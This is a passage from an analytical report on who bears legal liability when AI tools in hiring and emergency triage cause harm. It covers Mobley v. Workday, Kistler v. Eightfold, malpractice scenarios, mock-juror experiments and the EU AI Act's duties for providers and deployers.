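The agent theory depends on the employer handing over part of the decision, so the quality of human review directly affects the vendor's liability. If recruiters read every application and often disagree with the score, Workday can argue that its customers made the decisions themselves. That argument is weaker if recruiters reject every applicant labeled "low" without looking, because the review is then nominal.

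Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, the main scholarly defence of vendor liability so far, builds a test on this. A vendor that only supplies a database is not an agent, and one whose software rejects people automatically is. For recommendations that a recruiter can refuse, Chang would ask whether recruiters "functionally rubber-stamp" them. Judge Lin's orders put less weight on what recruiters do:

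| How the tool is used | Judge Lin's orders | Chang's test |
|---|---|---|
| It applies only the employer's own rule | Vendor is not an agent | Vendor is not an agent |
| It scores applicants and rejects some automatically | Vendor can be an agent | Vendor is an agent |
| It scores applicants, and recruiters almost always follow the scores | Vendor can be an agent | Vendor is an agent |
| It scores applicants, and recruiters often depart from the scores | Unsettled, but recommending can count as taking part | Vendor is probably not an agent |

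Chang's test fits the idea of delegation better, but under it the same product could make Workday an agent of one employer and not of another, depending on how busy their recruiters were. That could hurt applicants, because it supports Workday's argument that a court would have to examine agency job by job, which could defeat a nationwide class. Judge Lin avoided the problem in 2025 by asking whether the scoring system disadvantages older people, a question that has the same answer however much weight each employer gives the scores. In 2027 she will have to decide whether that question is still enough to keep the class together, now that both sides have gathered evidence.

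Chang also argues that even a recruiter's independent judgement shouldn't always protect the vendor. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a manager's own judgement doesn't necessarily break the causal link between a biased subordinate's actions and a dismissal. By analogy, a biased score could still cause a rejection that a recruiter approved. This is factually plausible, because people with the final say often passed the bias on in the experiments on biased hiring advice. But *Staub* was about a person's bias, and courts may not extend it to a score that nobody intended to be biased.

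The employer can be liable for disparate impact in every row of the table because it chose to use the tool, even if it didn't know about the disparity. Careful review may reduce the disparity, as it did in the slates recruiters reviewed at Jobindex, but balancing the final numbers is not a complete defence. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that one discriminatory step in a selection process can be unlawful even if the overall result is balanced. If software screens out too many Black applicants and a recruiter restores the balance by choosing more of those who remain, the applicants who were screened out can still sue.

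The recruiter is unlikely to have to pay. The federal appeals court that covers California has held that individual supervisors aren't personally liable under Title VII or the age discrimination law, partly because it reasoned that an employer facing liability will correct its staff.

### Arguments about control and cost

The hardest legal objection to the agent theory is about control. In ordinary agency law, an agent acts on someone else's behalf and under that person's control. An employer can't inspect Workday's scoring method or supervise it as it runs, so a critic can argue that Workday is an independent supplier, not an agent. Chang replies that the employer needs only a right of control, even one it rarely uses. Employers can switch features off, reconfigure them, overrule individual results or end the contract.

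This answer is sound but limited. If being able to cancel a subscription counts as control, customers control almost all their suppliers, including those that sell them spreadsheet software. The distinction between agents and ordinary suppliers therefore depends almost entirely on whether the customer has delegated a hiring function.

Customers' control over Workday's tools also creates difficulties for both sides. Workday's statement that customers have "full control" helps it deny that they delegated anything, but control by the customer is part of what makes a supplier an agent. Judge Lin distinguished Workday from an individual supervisor partly because its customers allegedly did not control its tools tightly. The applicants therefore need to show enough control to make Workday an agent, but not so much that suing the employer would be sufficient.

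Another objection is that liability on this scale could cripple the software industry. Chang points out that staffing agencies and recruiters have lived with agency liability for decades, and that vendors and employers can agree in their contracts who will bear the cost. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a staffing agency's mistake affects the people it handles, while one flawed scoring method can affect applicants at hundreds of employers. This wider reach is also the best practical argument for vendor liability. The vendor can fix the method once for everybody, and an employer with 30 vacancies may never have enough data to notice the problem.

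Vendor liability would also give vendors a reason to care whether their customers actually review the tools' results. But Workday's contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data without a court order, so it couldn't simply check how often recruiters open the applications its tools score as "low".

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley, arguing that he had plausibly described Workday as an agent. Chang describes how federal policy then changed. The EEOC removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website in January 2025. In April 2025 an executive order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and declared a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts". In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules under Title VI, a separate law that does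 not govern private employers as such.

None of this removes an applicant's right to sue. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, and a president can't repeal a statute by executive order. Chang argues that the agent theory is equally safe because Judge Lin based it on the words "any agent" and their ordinary legal meaning, without deferring to the EEOC.

The practical loss is still large, because the EEOC can investigate an employer without waiting for an applicant to work out that software was involved. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* say there have been few lawsuits over these tools because many applicants don't know that employers use them. Enforcement now depends more on private lawyers. In January 2026, Judge Lin said evidence suggested that Mobley's lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", and she questioned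 whether they could handle a class action.

### Kistler v. Eightfold: the profile as a consumer report

Another lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold*, does not depend on who made the hiring decision. Job applicants filed it on 20 January 2026 against Eightfold AI, which sells software that recommends candidates to recruiters. They are suing under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law, which regulate companies that compile reports about people for others to use. The applicants say that Eightfold's profiles of them are consumer reports, like a credit file or a background check.

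If they are right, applicants would gain rights that discrimination law doesn't provide. The federal act requires an employer to get a person's permission before obtaining such a report for hiring, and to give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. The person can also dispute mistakes in the report. Human review makes little difference, because a recruiter who studies a report carefully has still used it. The company that compiles the information would also have its own duties, as in the SCHUFA case.

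Unlike the plaintiffs in *Mobley*, the applicants suing Eightfold wouldn't need to prove with statistics that the software disadvantages any group. If they won, they would get notice and a chance to correct errors. But Eightfold wouldn't have to make its scoring fairer, and a ranking based on an accurate profile can still be discriminatory.

Chang thinks the lawyers chose consumer law because Eightfold only recommends candidates, which makes it harder to call an agent. That may be part of the reason, but Workday describes its own tools in much the same way. The federal retreat and the cost of proving disparate impact would be enough to explain the choice.

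### Companies further upstream

None of these rulings applies to a model provider. Workday, the only defendant in *Mobley*, is a vendor of screening tools, and so is Eightfold. Chang argues that the agent theory doesn't cover a company that publishes a model for anyone to download, because an employer that runs the model itself has not asked the publisher to act on its behalf.

Chang also uses *Walters v. OpenAI* to show the limits of the theory. In that 2025 case, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information. The journalist recognised the error within about an hour and a half. Chang argues that nobody had handed a decision to OpenAI, because the journalist chose the question and judged the answer. The case was about defamation, so it offers little guidance on hiring.

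Neither example covers a vendor that sends résumés to a model provider and pays for each answer. The provider has a contract with the vendor but not with the employer, and may not know that the text is a job application. In these respects it resembles the spreadsheet company. But if the vendor adds little more than an instruction to rank the candidates, most of the judgement about who is suitable comes from the model. An applicant could then argue that the provider took part in the decision, as Workday allegedly did. That argument may be easier to make in California, where regulations now define an agent as someone who acts for an employer "directly or indirectly".

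## Malpractice claims when a clinician used AI

An injured patient can sue the nurse or doctor personally, whereas a rejected job applicant usually can't sue the recruiter. Suppose a patient arrives at an American emergency department with pain in the upper back. The triage software suggests level 4, the nurse accepts it, and the patient waits. Two hours later the patient collapses with a tear in the aorta, the main artery from the heart, and dies that night.

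The family could sue the nurse, the hospital and the company that developed the software. No court has yet settled how to divide liability in a case like this. In Stanford Health Policy's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*, the law professor Michelle Mello calls the signals from courts about AI "pretty faint", but thinks older cases about ordinary software show how judges are likely to approach claims involving AI.

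In all three claims, the family must prove causation by showing that prompt treatment would probably have saved the patient. On the estimates given earlier, this kind of tear adds 0.5 to 2 percentage points to the risk of death each hour, so a two-hour wait adds only about 1 to 4 points. The defendants can therefore argue that the delay probably made no difference. The family can answer that averages are weak evidence about a patient who was stable on arrival and could have had surgery before collapsing. Some states also compensate families for a lost chance of survival, which makes the claim easier to prove.

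### The nurse and the doctor

The jury would have to decide what a reasonably careful triage nurse would have done, usually after hearing experts hired by each side. Those experts may not need to understand the software. The law firm Holland & Knight (2018) describes a malpractice case about a patient who died after taking weight-loss drugs that a computer program had recommended. A physician could testify that the drugs were inappropriate without knowing how the program worked. Similarly, an experienced triage nurse could testify that this patient belonged in level 2 without being able to explain why the software suggested level 4.

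The claimant's main obstacle is showing that a careful nurse would have disagreed with the software. Many careful nurses would have chosen level 4 without the software for a patient who had normal vital signs and described a dull ache after moving furniture. But the software's suggestion is a poor defence if the patient was grey and sweating.

It is less clear how much weight the AI's suggestion should carry. Berz (2026) discusses this question under English law in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. A doctor who follows official clinical guidelines usually has strong evidence of acting reasonably, and one who departs from them needs to explain why. A hospital's AI tool could acquire a similar status. But Berz argues that doctors don't have a duty to follow a tool just because it is more accurate than they are on average. The institution must also have validated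 the tool, and the clinician must have enough information to judge whether its output makes sense for the patient. TriageGO's short explanations give nurses only some of that information.

The emergency doctor is harder to sue because no doctor had examined the patient. That could change if a doctor checked the list of waiting patients, saw the patient's triage score of 4 and moved on. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that legal and medical experts worry about software misjudging how ill a patient is without the doctor knowing.

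### The hospital

An American hospital generally has to pay for injuries that its employees negligently cause at work, so the family would probably sue the hospital even if the nurse made the mistake. This claim fails if the nurse was careful, and it can also fail if the careless person was a contractor. Legal Newsline describes an Alabama case, which did not involve AI, about a man who died after a visit to an emergency room. The state's supreme court ruled for the hospital because its nurses had met the standard of care and the doctor was a contractor.

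The family could instead argue that the hospital itself was careless in choosing, setting up or monitoring the software, even if the nurse wasn't careless. For example, if TriageGO's usual one-level limit on overrides stopped the nurse from moving the patient to level 2, the hospital's settings contributed to the delay.

A hospital may also remove an older safeguard when it introduces software. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello's presentation for nurses, describes an imaginary hospital whose tool alerts the bedside nurse when it puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 25% or more. Previously, nurses had screened patients at the start of every shift. If such a hospital stopped the screening and a patient whom the tool scored at 20% then died of sepsis, the family could argue that the hospital had removed the check that would have caught it. They could argue this even if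 the bedside nurse had done nothing wrong.

The main obstacle is the lack of a settled standard for how much testing and monitoring a careful hospital does. Failure would be easier to prove if a hospital never tested its tool on its own patients and a test would have shown that the tool underrates the urgency of patients with back pain. But the family would need the hospital's data to show this. Berz argues that English courts can draw conclusions against a hospital or company that controlled the relevant records and failed to keep or disclose them. Otherwise, a defendant could benefit from knowing as little as possible about its own software.

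### The developer

Telecare Aware's *Another icy bucket*, which summarises Mello and Neel Guha's study of court cases, reports that patients harmed by defective software for managing care or resources typically bring product liability claims against the developer. The family in the triage case could do the same, but American courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product. The EU's new product liability directive avoids this problem by explicitly naming software as a product.

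The main obstacle is proving a defect. One wrong rating isn't enough, because even a well-designed tool will sometimes be wrong. The family would need an expert to show that the software had a flaw, such as training data with too few aortic tears, and that a practical alternative would have rated this patient higher. The developer holds much of the evidence, such as TriageGO's proprietary cut-offs.

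The developer would also blame the nurse and the hospital. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* notes that an injury could result from the tool, the way a clinician used it, or both, and concludes that no clear framework has emerged for claims against AI developers.

### A judgment about heart-screening software

The most useful American judgment so far is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, an Alabama case available on FindLaw, although the software applied fixed screening rules and the opinion doesn't describe it as AI. In 2015 Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for a heart check because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic ran tests that HeartWise had designed and sent the company the measurements. HeartWise's staff entered them into its software, which marked each result as normal or abnormal.

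The software marked an ultrasound of Sampson's heart as normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him in effect that he was healthy. He died 17 days later of an inherited heart condition.

In 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court rejected his widow's negligence claim against HeartWise. Bettelheim reports that the company escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to the doctors. This was part of the reason, but the opinion gives several others:

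- The widow accused HeartWise of failing to diagnose the condition and misreading the tests. Under the agreement, these jobs belonged to the clinic.
- HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for the accuracy of its screening rules, but she had not alleged a mistake in either.
- She never alleged in her complaint that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently. Her own cardiology expert blamed the clinic for using it on a 29-year-old when it was built for people in their fifties.
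- Her claims concerned medical care, and she had conceded that the state's malpractice law did not cover HeartWise.

A developer therefore can't assume that a clause about "final decision-making authority" will always protect it. In the triage case, the family should claim that the developer built an inaccurate model, not that it failed to diagnose an aortic tear. The Alabama court didn't have to decide whether a claim about an inaccurate model would succeed.

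The court also revived a fraud claim against HeartWise over its marketing. A brochure had promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", but the company argued in court that its programme only screened people and didn't diagnose them. Vendors of triage software face the same problem if they advertise that a tool finds patients whom nurses miss, then argue after an injury that it only offers suggestions.

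The malpractice claims against the doctors could also proceed, but on procedural grounds. The trial judge had dismissed them without the doctors requesting it, and according to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, those claims had never properly come before the trial court. The supreme court did not decide whether the doctors had been careless to accept a "normal" result.

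### Lawsuits over AI tools

More recent lawsuits do involve AI, but so far they have produced only allegations and denials. Two patients who had strokes after sinus surgery have sued Acclarent over TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent announced the addition of AI to the system in 2021, according to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News. Futurism's *Cut Carotids* reports that one lawsuit argues the product was safer before the change. This could help prove a defect because the older version is an existing example of an alternative design.

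Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system, according to MedBound Times' *AI Enters Operating Rooms, Raising Alarms Over Surgical Errors and Patient Safety*. Its parent company says no evidence links the AI to the injuries.

A Brazilian dispute is closer to the triage example. IBTimes UK's *Brazilian Woman Dies After AI Flags Her as Too Low a Priority* reports that Rebeca Molina, a 32-year-old psychologist, died after waiting five days for an intensive care bed. Her family blames software that the state of Minas Gerais uses to allocate beds. Her sister, who is also the family's lawyer, says that Molina should have scored 10 for severity but that the system would accept only 6.8, so other patients moved ahead of her. The state health department says transfers depend on finding a vacancy.

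If the family is right, the bedside doctors recognised how ill Molina was but could not change the score. The case against the clinicians would then be much weaker than if a nurse had accepted a bad suggestion, and the case against whoever designed and ran the system would be stronger.

Companies that build general-purpose models have mostly avoided this kind of liability. *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology*, a medical review, finds limited precedent for holding them responsible, partly because they advise users to consult a professional. A lawsuit reported by The News International (*OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims*, 2026) may test that defence. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care for a blood clot in his lung. No clinician reviewed ChatGPT's advice before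 it reached him, so OpenAI can't argue that a nurse should have caught the mistake. A ruling for Winters would therefore offer little guidance on liability for a hospital tool whose output a nurse reviews.

### How mock jurors judge a missed brain bleed

With so few judgments, experiments with mock jurors are the best evidence of how AI might affect a malpractice trial. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published one in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked 1,334 adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or a lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* explains that participants read one of five versions, with different information about AI. These are the main results for the brain bleed:

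| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | about 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50.0% |
| The AI missed it too, and how often the AI's all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

Far more people found against the radiologist when the AI had flagged the bleed, even though the radiologist made the same mistake each time. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that an even higher share, 78.7%, found against the radiologist for missing a cancer that the AI had flagged.

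Agreement with the AI may not have protected the radiologist much. At most about 270 people judged each version, so the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance. The nurse in the triage example, who agreed with software that was also wrong, therefore can't rely on that agreement for protection. A nurse who overrode a correct level 2 and entered a 4 would probably face a much higher risk of liability.

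Telling participants about the AI's errors helped the radiologist. Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think AI gets everything right, and become more sympathetic when they learn it doesn't. The figure may also have fallen from 50% to about a third for another reason. If the AI's all-clears are rarely wrong, a bleed it missed was probably hard to see, and a careful radiologist might have missed it too.

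People were also less likely to side with the patient when they learned the error rate of an AI that had correctly flagged the problem. In a lawsuit over a dismissed sepsis alert, the doctor could therefore have a stronger defense if they showed the jury that most such alerts are false. Error rates measured by a hospital could help protect its staff in this way, but they could also help a patient show that the hospital kept using a poor tool.

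### Reading the scan before and after the AI

Bernstein and colleagues next tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects blame, in a 2026 *Nature Health* study detailed in the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. The study again used a case in which the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed but the radiologist missed it. The patient received a drug that makes bleeding worse and suffered irreversible brain damage. Some of the 282 participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had looked twice, before and after seeing the result.

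With one reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) with two. The difference of 22 percentage points is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The rate with two readings was roughly the same as the rate for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment.

The study can't show whether the difference arose because participants respected the independent first opinion or because they gave the radiologist credit for looking twice. A third group, in which the radiologist looked twice after seeing the AI's result, would have helped to separate these explanations. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce blame when the AI also misses the problem, as it did in the triage example.

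The second reading did not help this patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that the researchers expect double reading to improve accuracy by reducing automation bias, but they tested only how people assign blame. The dermatologists described earlier, who also judged each case first, ignored most of the AI's useful corrections. A hospital could adopt double reading and reduce its legal risk, but still lose much of the benefit of a good tool.

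It could also take a lot of staff time. A radiologist who reads every scan twice gets through fewer of them, but triage nurses would need only seconds to record a first judgement.

Mock jurors are a limited guide to real trials because they read a short description, don't hear opposing experts and don't have to reach a verdict together. Lawyers settle most malpractice claims before trial, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out. But jurors' attitudes can still affect those settlements, because lawyers who expect jurors to punish disagreement with AI will demand or offer more.

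### The same treatment, with and without the AI's support

Radiologists in these experiments were wrong to disagree with the AI, so participants may have blamed them only for ignoring a correct warning. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement with AI from the treatment the patient received. It described a doctor who accepted or rejected a hospital AI's advice on chemotherapy for a patient with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose, and the doctor gave one of the two. The patient was harmed in every version.

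Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. Arranged by the dose the patient received, the average ratings from 1,202 American adults were:

| Dose given | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor rejected the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The doctor's rating was 0.42 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose given, whichever dose that was. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by 0.29 points. Agreement with the AI therefore seems to have mattered about as much as following ordinary medical practice, the traditional basis for judging malpractice.

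The effects were modest, and even the lowest average rating was above the middle of the scale. But they also appeared among German physicians. The researchers surveyed 248 of them because German judges rely heavily on court-appointed experts. When the AI recommended the standard dose, these physicians rated a doctor who accepted the advice 6.03 on average and one who rejected it 5.31.

The American results replicate an earlier experiment with 2,000 adults, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). Lawyers had worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from using AI, but Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that it need not. The risk that the law will discourage doctors from disagreeing with AI now looks at least as serious.

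### Why following the AI can be safer for the clinician

Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A radiologist who thinks a flagged scan is clear can avoid that risk by ordering another test. The patient then has the anxiety, discomfort and expense of a test the radiologist didn't think necessary. Toro-Tobon describes the same pressure on a doctor whose AI flags a harmless thyroid cyst.

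A clinician who mainly wants to avoid lawsuits is safest accepting the more urgent rating, whether it is the AI's or their own. Patients rarely sue because a nurse rated them too urgent, so a nurse who raises the AI's rating from level 4 to level 2 takes little legal risk. The risk comes from rating a patient as less urgent than the AI did.

Liability can conflict with careful review. Suppose that software puts 100 patients in level 2, and a nurse examines them and believes they all belong in the less urgent level 3. The nurse is right about 98 of them and wrong about two. If a missed emergency does 20 times as much harm as a needless upgrade, overriding the software avoids 98 units of harm and creates 40, so the nurse should override it. But nobody will thank the nurse for the 98 correct decisions, while each of the other two could lead to a lawsuit in which the records show that the software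 was right.

If the nurse were wrong more than about once in 21 cases, accepting the higher rating would be better for patients as well as legally safer. But a nurse who fears being sued has the same reason to accept it even when wrong less often than that. The people harmed by needless upgrades are mostly other patients, who wait longer and never learn why.

In the TriageGO study, nurses did better than the tool because of the cases where they overrode it. If in some of those cases they rated a patient as less urgent than the tool had, fear of liability would discourage the judgement that made human review worthwhile.

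### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, and the blamed operator similarly protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

The triage nurse could fit this description well. The hospital chose the software, set the limits on overrides and decided how many nurses worked the shift. The developer chose the training data and the cut-offs. The nurse had a few minutes with the patient and a number on a screen, but it is the nurse's name that appears beside the triage level 4.

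Writing in the BMJ in 2026, Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that American, European and World Health Organization guidance all recommends that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it. They argue that this makes clinicians the final guarantors of safety for systems they can't see inside, when they are already short of time. They also note that hospitals often develop their own risk scores for emergency departments, and that these are often unregulated. A nurse may therefore be the last person to check the output of a tool that no outside body has examined.

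In a Lancet viewpoint, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that current rules place responsibility on individuals "while obscuring institutional complicity", according to the summary published by HIFA. They also argue that a single reviewer can miss harms that fall on particular groups of patients. Recruiters have the same difficulty noticing group bias when they review one applicant at a time. This difficulty is a good reason not to make one nurse answerable for a pattern across thousands of patients.

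Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers suggest that responsibility shifts unfairly to the operator because people think the operator controls the technology.

The experiments by Bernstein and colleagues are better evidence that people penalize clinicians for disagreeing with AI than that people blame clinicians for the AI's own mistakes. Participants judged only the radiologist, so they could not blame a hospital or developer. When the AI and the radiologist both failed, participants blamed the radiologist no more than when there was no AI.

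The law also gives the nurse some protection that the crumple zone idea leaves out. A jury is supposed to consider what a careful nurse could have done in the same circumstances, including the shortage of time and information. If a careful nurse could not have seen the danger, the claim against the nurse should fail. And since the hospital usually pays for its employees' negligence, the nurse is more likely to lose a job or reputation than personal assets. But neither protection spares the nurse a long lawsuit, and the hospital may not pay for a contracted doctor's negligence.

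### Duties that software doesn't remove

The best reply to these criticisms is that clinicians already had duties to patients before AI was introduced. A nurse has to look at the patient, take the pulse correctly and act on obvious signs of danger. If using software made the nurse immune from claims, a patient the nurse ignored would have less protection than before. Berz similarly wants the clinician to remain the legally accountable decision-maker, while institutions and developers take on more of the burden of justifying the tool.

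This reply justifies holding nurses responsible for what they could reasonably have noticed, but not for a flaw that only a study of thousands of patients could reveal.

Doctors' position is harder to defend if they want authority over AI without responsibility for it. In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, adopted policies to keep AI under physician oversight. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) quotes the AMA's chief executive saying AI "cannot replace physician judgment". In November the AMA called for laws to shield physicians from liability when AI products injure patients, provided the physicians used them as intended.

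The two positions are compatible if the shield covers only errors that a physician couldn't reasonably have detected. The AMA gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results that the physician can't check. But the phrase "used as intended" could also protect a physician who followed the software's manual exactly but ignored a patient's obvious distress, which is much less reasonable.

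### Moving liability to hospitals and developers

The AMA wants AI manufacturers and vendors, and possibly health systems that require staff to use a particular product, to pay for these injuries. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Abulibdeh and colleagues likewise propose moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. They would also give local communities control over the tools, including the power to suspend a harmful system.

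Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally favour making developers and vendors monitor performance, because hospitals find it hard to spot flaws in software they can't inspect. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes extra monitoring duties that don't reflect a product's actual risk. Each group would prefer someone else to do the monitoring, which is likely to uncover evidence for future lawsuits.

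Keeping AI triage safe takes both the developer and the hospital. The developer can compare results across many hospitals and correct the model for all of them. Only the hospital can see that its nurses have three minutes per patient, or that they accept every level 4 rating without checking it. The hospital also controls staffing and override settings. It is therefore the most sensible first defendant for a patient who sues, with the right to recover money from the developer if the model was defective.

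Fear of liability can also make hospitals too cautious. Stanford HAI (2024) warns that exaggerated fear of lawsuits could keep hospitals from adopting tools that prevent injuries, and that failing to adopt a useful tool could eventually be seen as harmful. A hospital that rejected TriageGO for legal reasons might avoid a few difficult lawsuits while its nurses continued to underestimate the urgency of a fifth of critically ill patients.

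Shielding clinicians from malpractice claims would be dangerous for patients if lawmakers did it before making claims against hospitals and developers workable. In *Sampson*, the negligence claim against the software company failed, but the malpractice claims against the doctors and their clinic survived. If a shield had blocked the malpractice claims too, the patient's widow would have had only a fraud claim, which depended on whether her husband had relied on a website.

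## The EU AI Act's division of duties, and European liability law

The EU's AI Act assigns duties in advance to the company that sells a tool, the organisation that uses it and the company that builds the underlying model, whereas courts in malpractice cases decide after an injury who should have done what. Regulators can enforce most of these duties with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act contains no right to compensation, so patients and job applicants have to sue for it under other laws.

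Most of the relevant duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The Act allows these systems, but the provider has to meet safety and documentation requirements before selling one, and the deployer has to follow rules when using it.

### Why hiring and triage tools are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment and emergency patient triage. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. AI that is one of these products, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an outside body must assess the product.

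The recruitment entry covers software that places targeted job adverts, filters applications or evaluates candidates. The European Commission also includes tools that search CV databases for suitable people, which would cover a recommender like the one at Jobindex. A fixed "kill question" probably falls outside the Act, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output.

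The Commission's examples for the triage entry include software that prioritises patients in emergency departments, so it is clear enough that the entry covers such software. Its wording is a little strange, though, because it refers to software that dispatches "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", and triage systems aren't dispatched. Sepsis alerts on an ordinary ward don't appear in Annex III, so they are high-risk only if they count as medical devices that need an outside assessment.

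### Adding a reviewer does not change the class

In the May 2026 draft, the European Commission states that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends. One example is a tool that ranks applicants, which is high-risk even though recruiters are free to override it, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. Another is a background-check tool that labels applicants low, medium or high risk. A person formally reviews the files, but the employer may drop the "high risk" applicants before anyone opens theirs, much as the British manager rejected the applicants marked red.

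New York City's law lets employers avoid its audit rule by giving other criteria more weight than the score. The EU AI Act doesn't allow this, which makes sense because a provider has to classify its product before selling it and can't know whether a customer's recruiters will read the applications. The drawback is that a provider has the same duties whether recruiters check its tool's output carefully or never question it.

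Article 6(3) does exempt some systems with an Annex III use. The Commission reads its four exceptions narrowly:

- *Narrow procedural tasks*, such as scheduling interviews or checking a lawyer's membership number against the official register.
- *Improving finished human work* without changing its substance, such as making a written assessment clearer.
- *Detecting patterns in past decisions*, such as auditing anonymised hiring records for bias. If the results lead someone to reconsider a decision, that person has to review it properly.
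- *Preparatory tasks*, such as converting file formats or sorting degrees into standard categories.

None of the exceptions applies if the system profiles people, which includes evaluating someone's likely performance at work. Almost any tool that scores applicants does this. Splitting the work among several programs or AI agents doesn't qualify a system for an exception, because the Commission would assess the parts together. A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

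The third exception could help employers, because it makes it easier to use software that checks all past decisions for group bias. But if the software also evaluates the personal characteristics of individual recruiters, it is profiling them and the exception no longer applies.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* shows that the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July. Secure Privacy (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The guidelines won't be binding, since only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

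### What each party has to do

Article 14 requires the system provider to design a high-risk tool so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable reviewers to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
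- intervene in the system or stop it.

The provider can build these measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to take.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy on its own. Planted errors misled physicians in the first Qazi trial despite their training, and professionals in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues followed a biased AI despite a warning. A warning in the provider's manual doesn't satisfy this item if it changes nobody's behaviour, because the whole list serves a general duty to make oversight effective.

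Under *Article 26*, published by the European Commission, a deployer such as a hospital or employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system endangers people even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the regulator, and stop using the system.

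The AI Act's list of what a reviewer needs does not include time. A regulator acting against an employer that gave managers 14 seconds per application would have to interpret "necessary support" as including time. That interpretation seems fair, but no court has tested it.

Articles 14 and 26 can apply to the same problem, such as TriageGO's usual one-level limit on overrides. If a European hospital bought a tool with that limit, Article 14 would require the provider to justify offering the setting. Article 26 would require the hospital to justify choosing it, since the limit restricts the nurse's authority.

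Neither article requires anyone to measure a catch rate or a false override rate. But a provider could include these measurements in its instructions, and the hospital or employer would then have to carry them out. For a triage tool, the instructions could tell hospitals to record each nurse's own rating before showing the software's.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Among other changes, it weakened a general duty to make sure that staff understand AI. Organisations now have to support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that deployers of high-risk systems still have a more specific training duty.

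The model provider's duties mainly concern documentation. Under Article 53, it must record how it built and tested its model, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, these rules have applied since 2 August 2025. They don't make the provider responsible for how a nurse or recruiter uses the finished tool.

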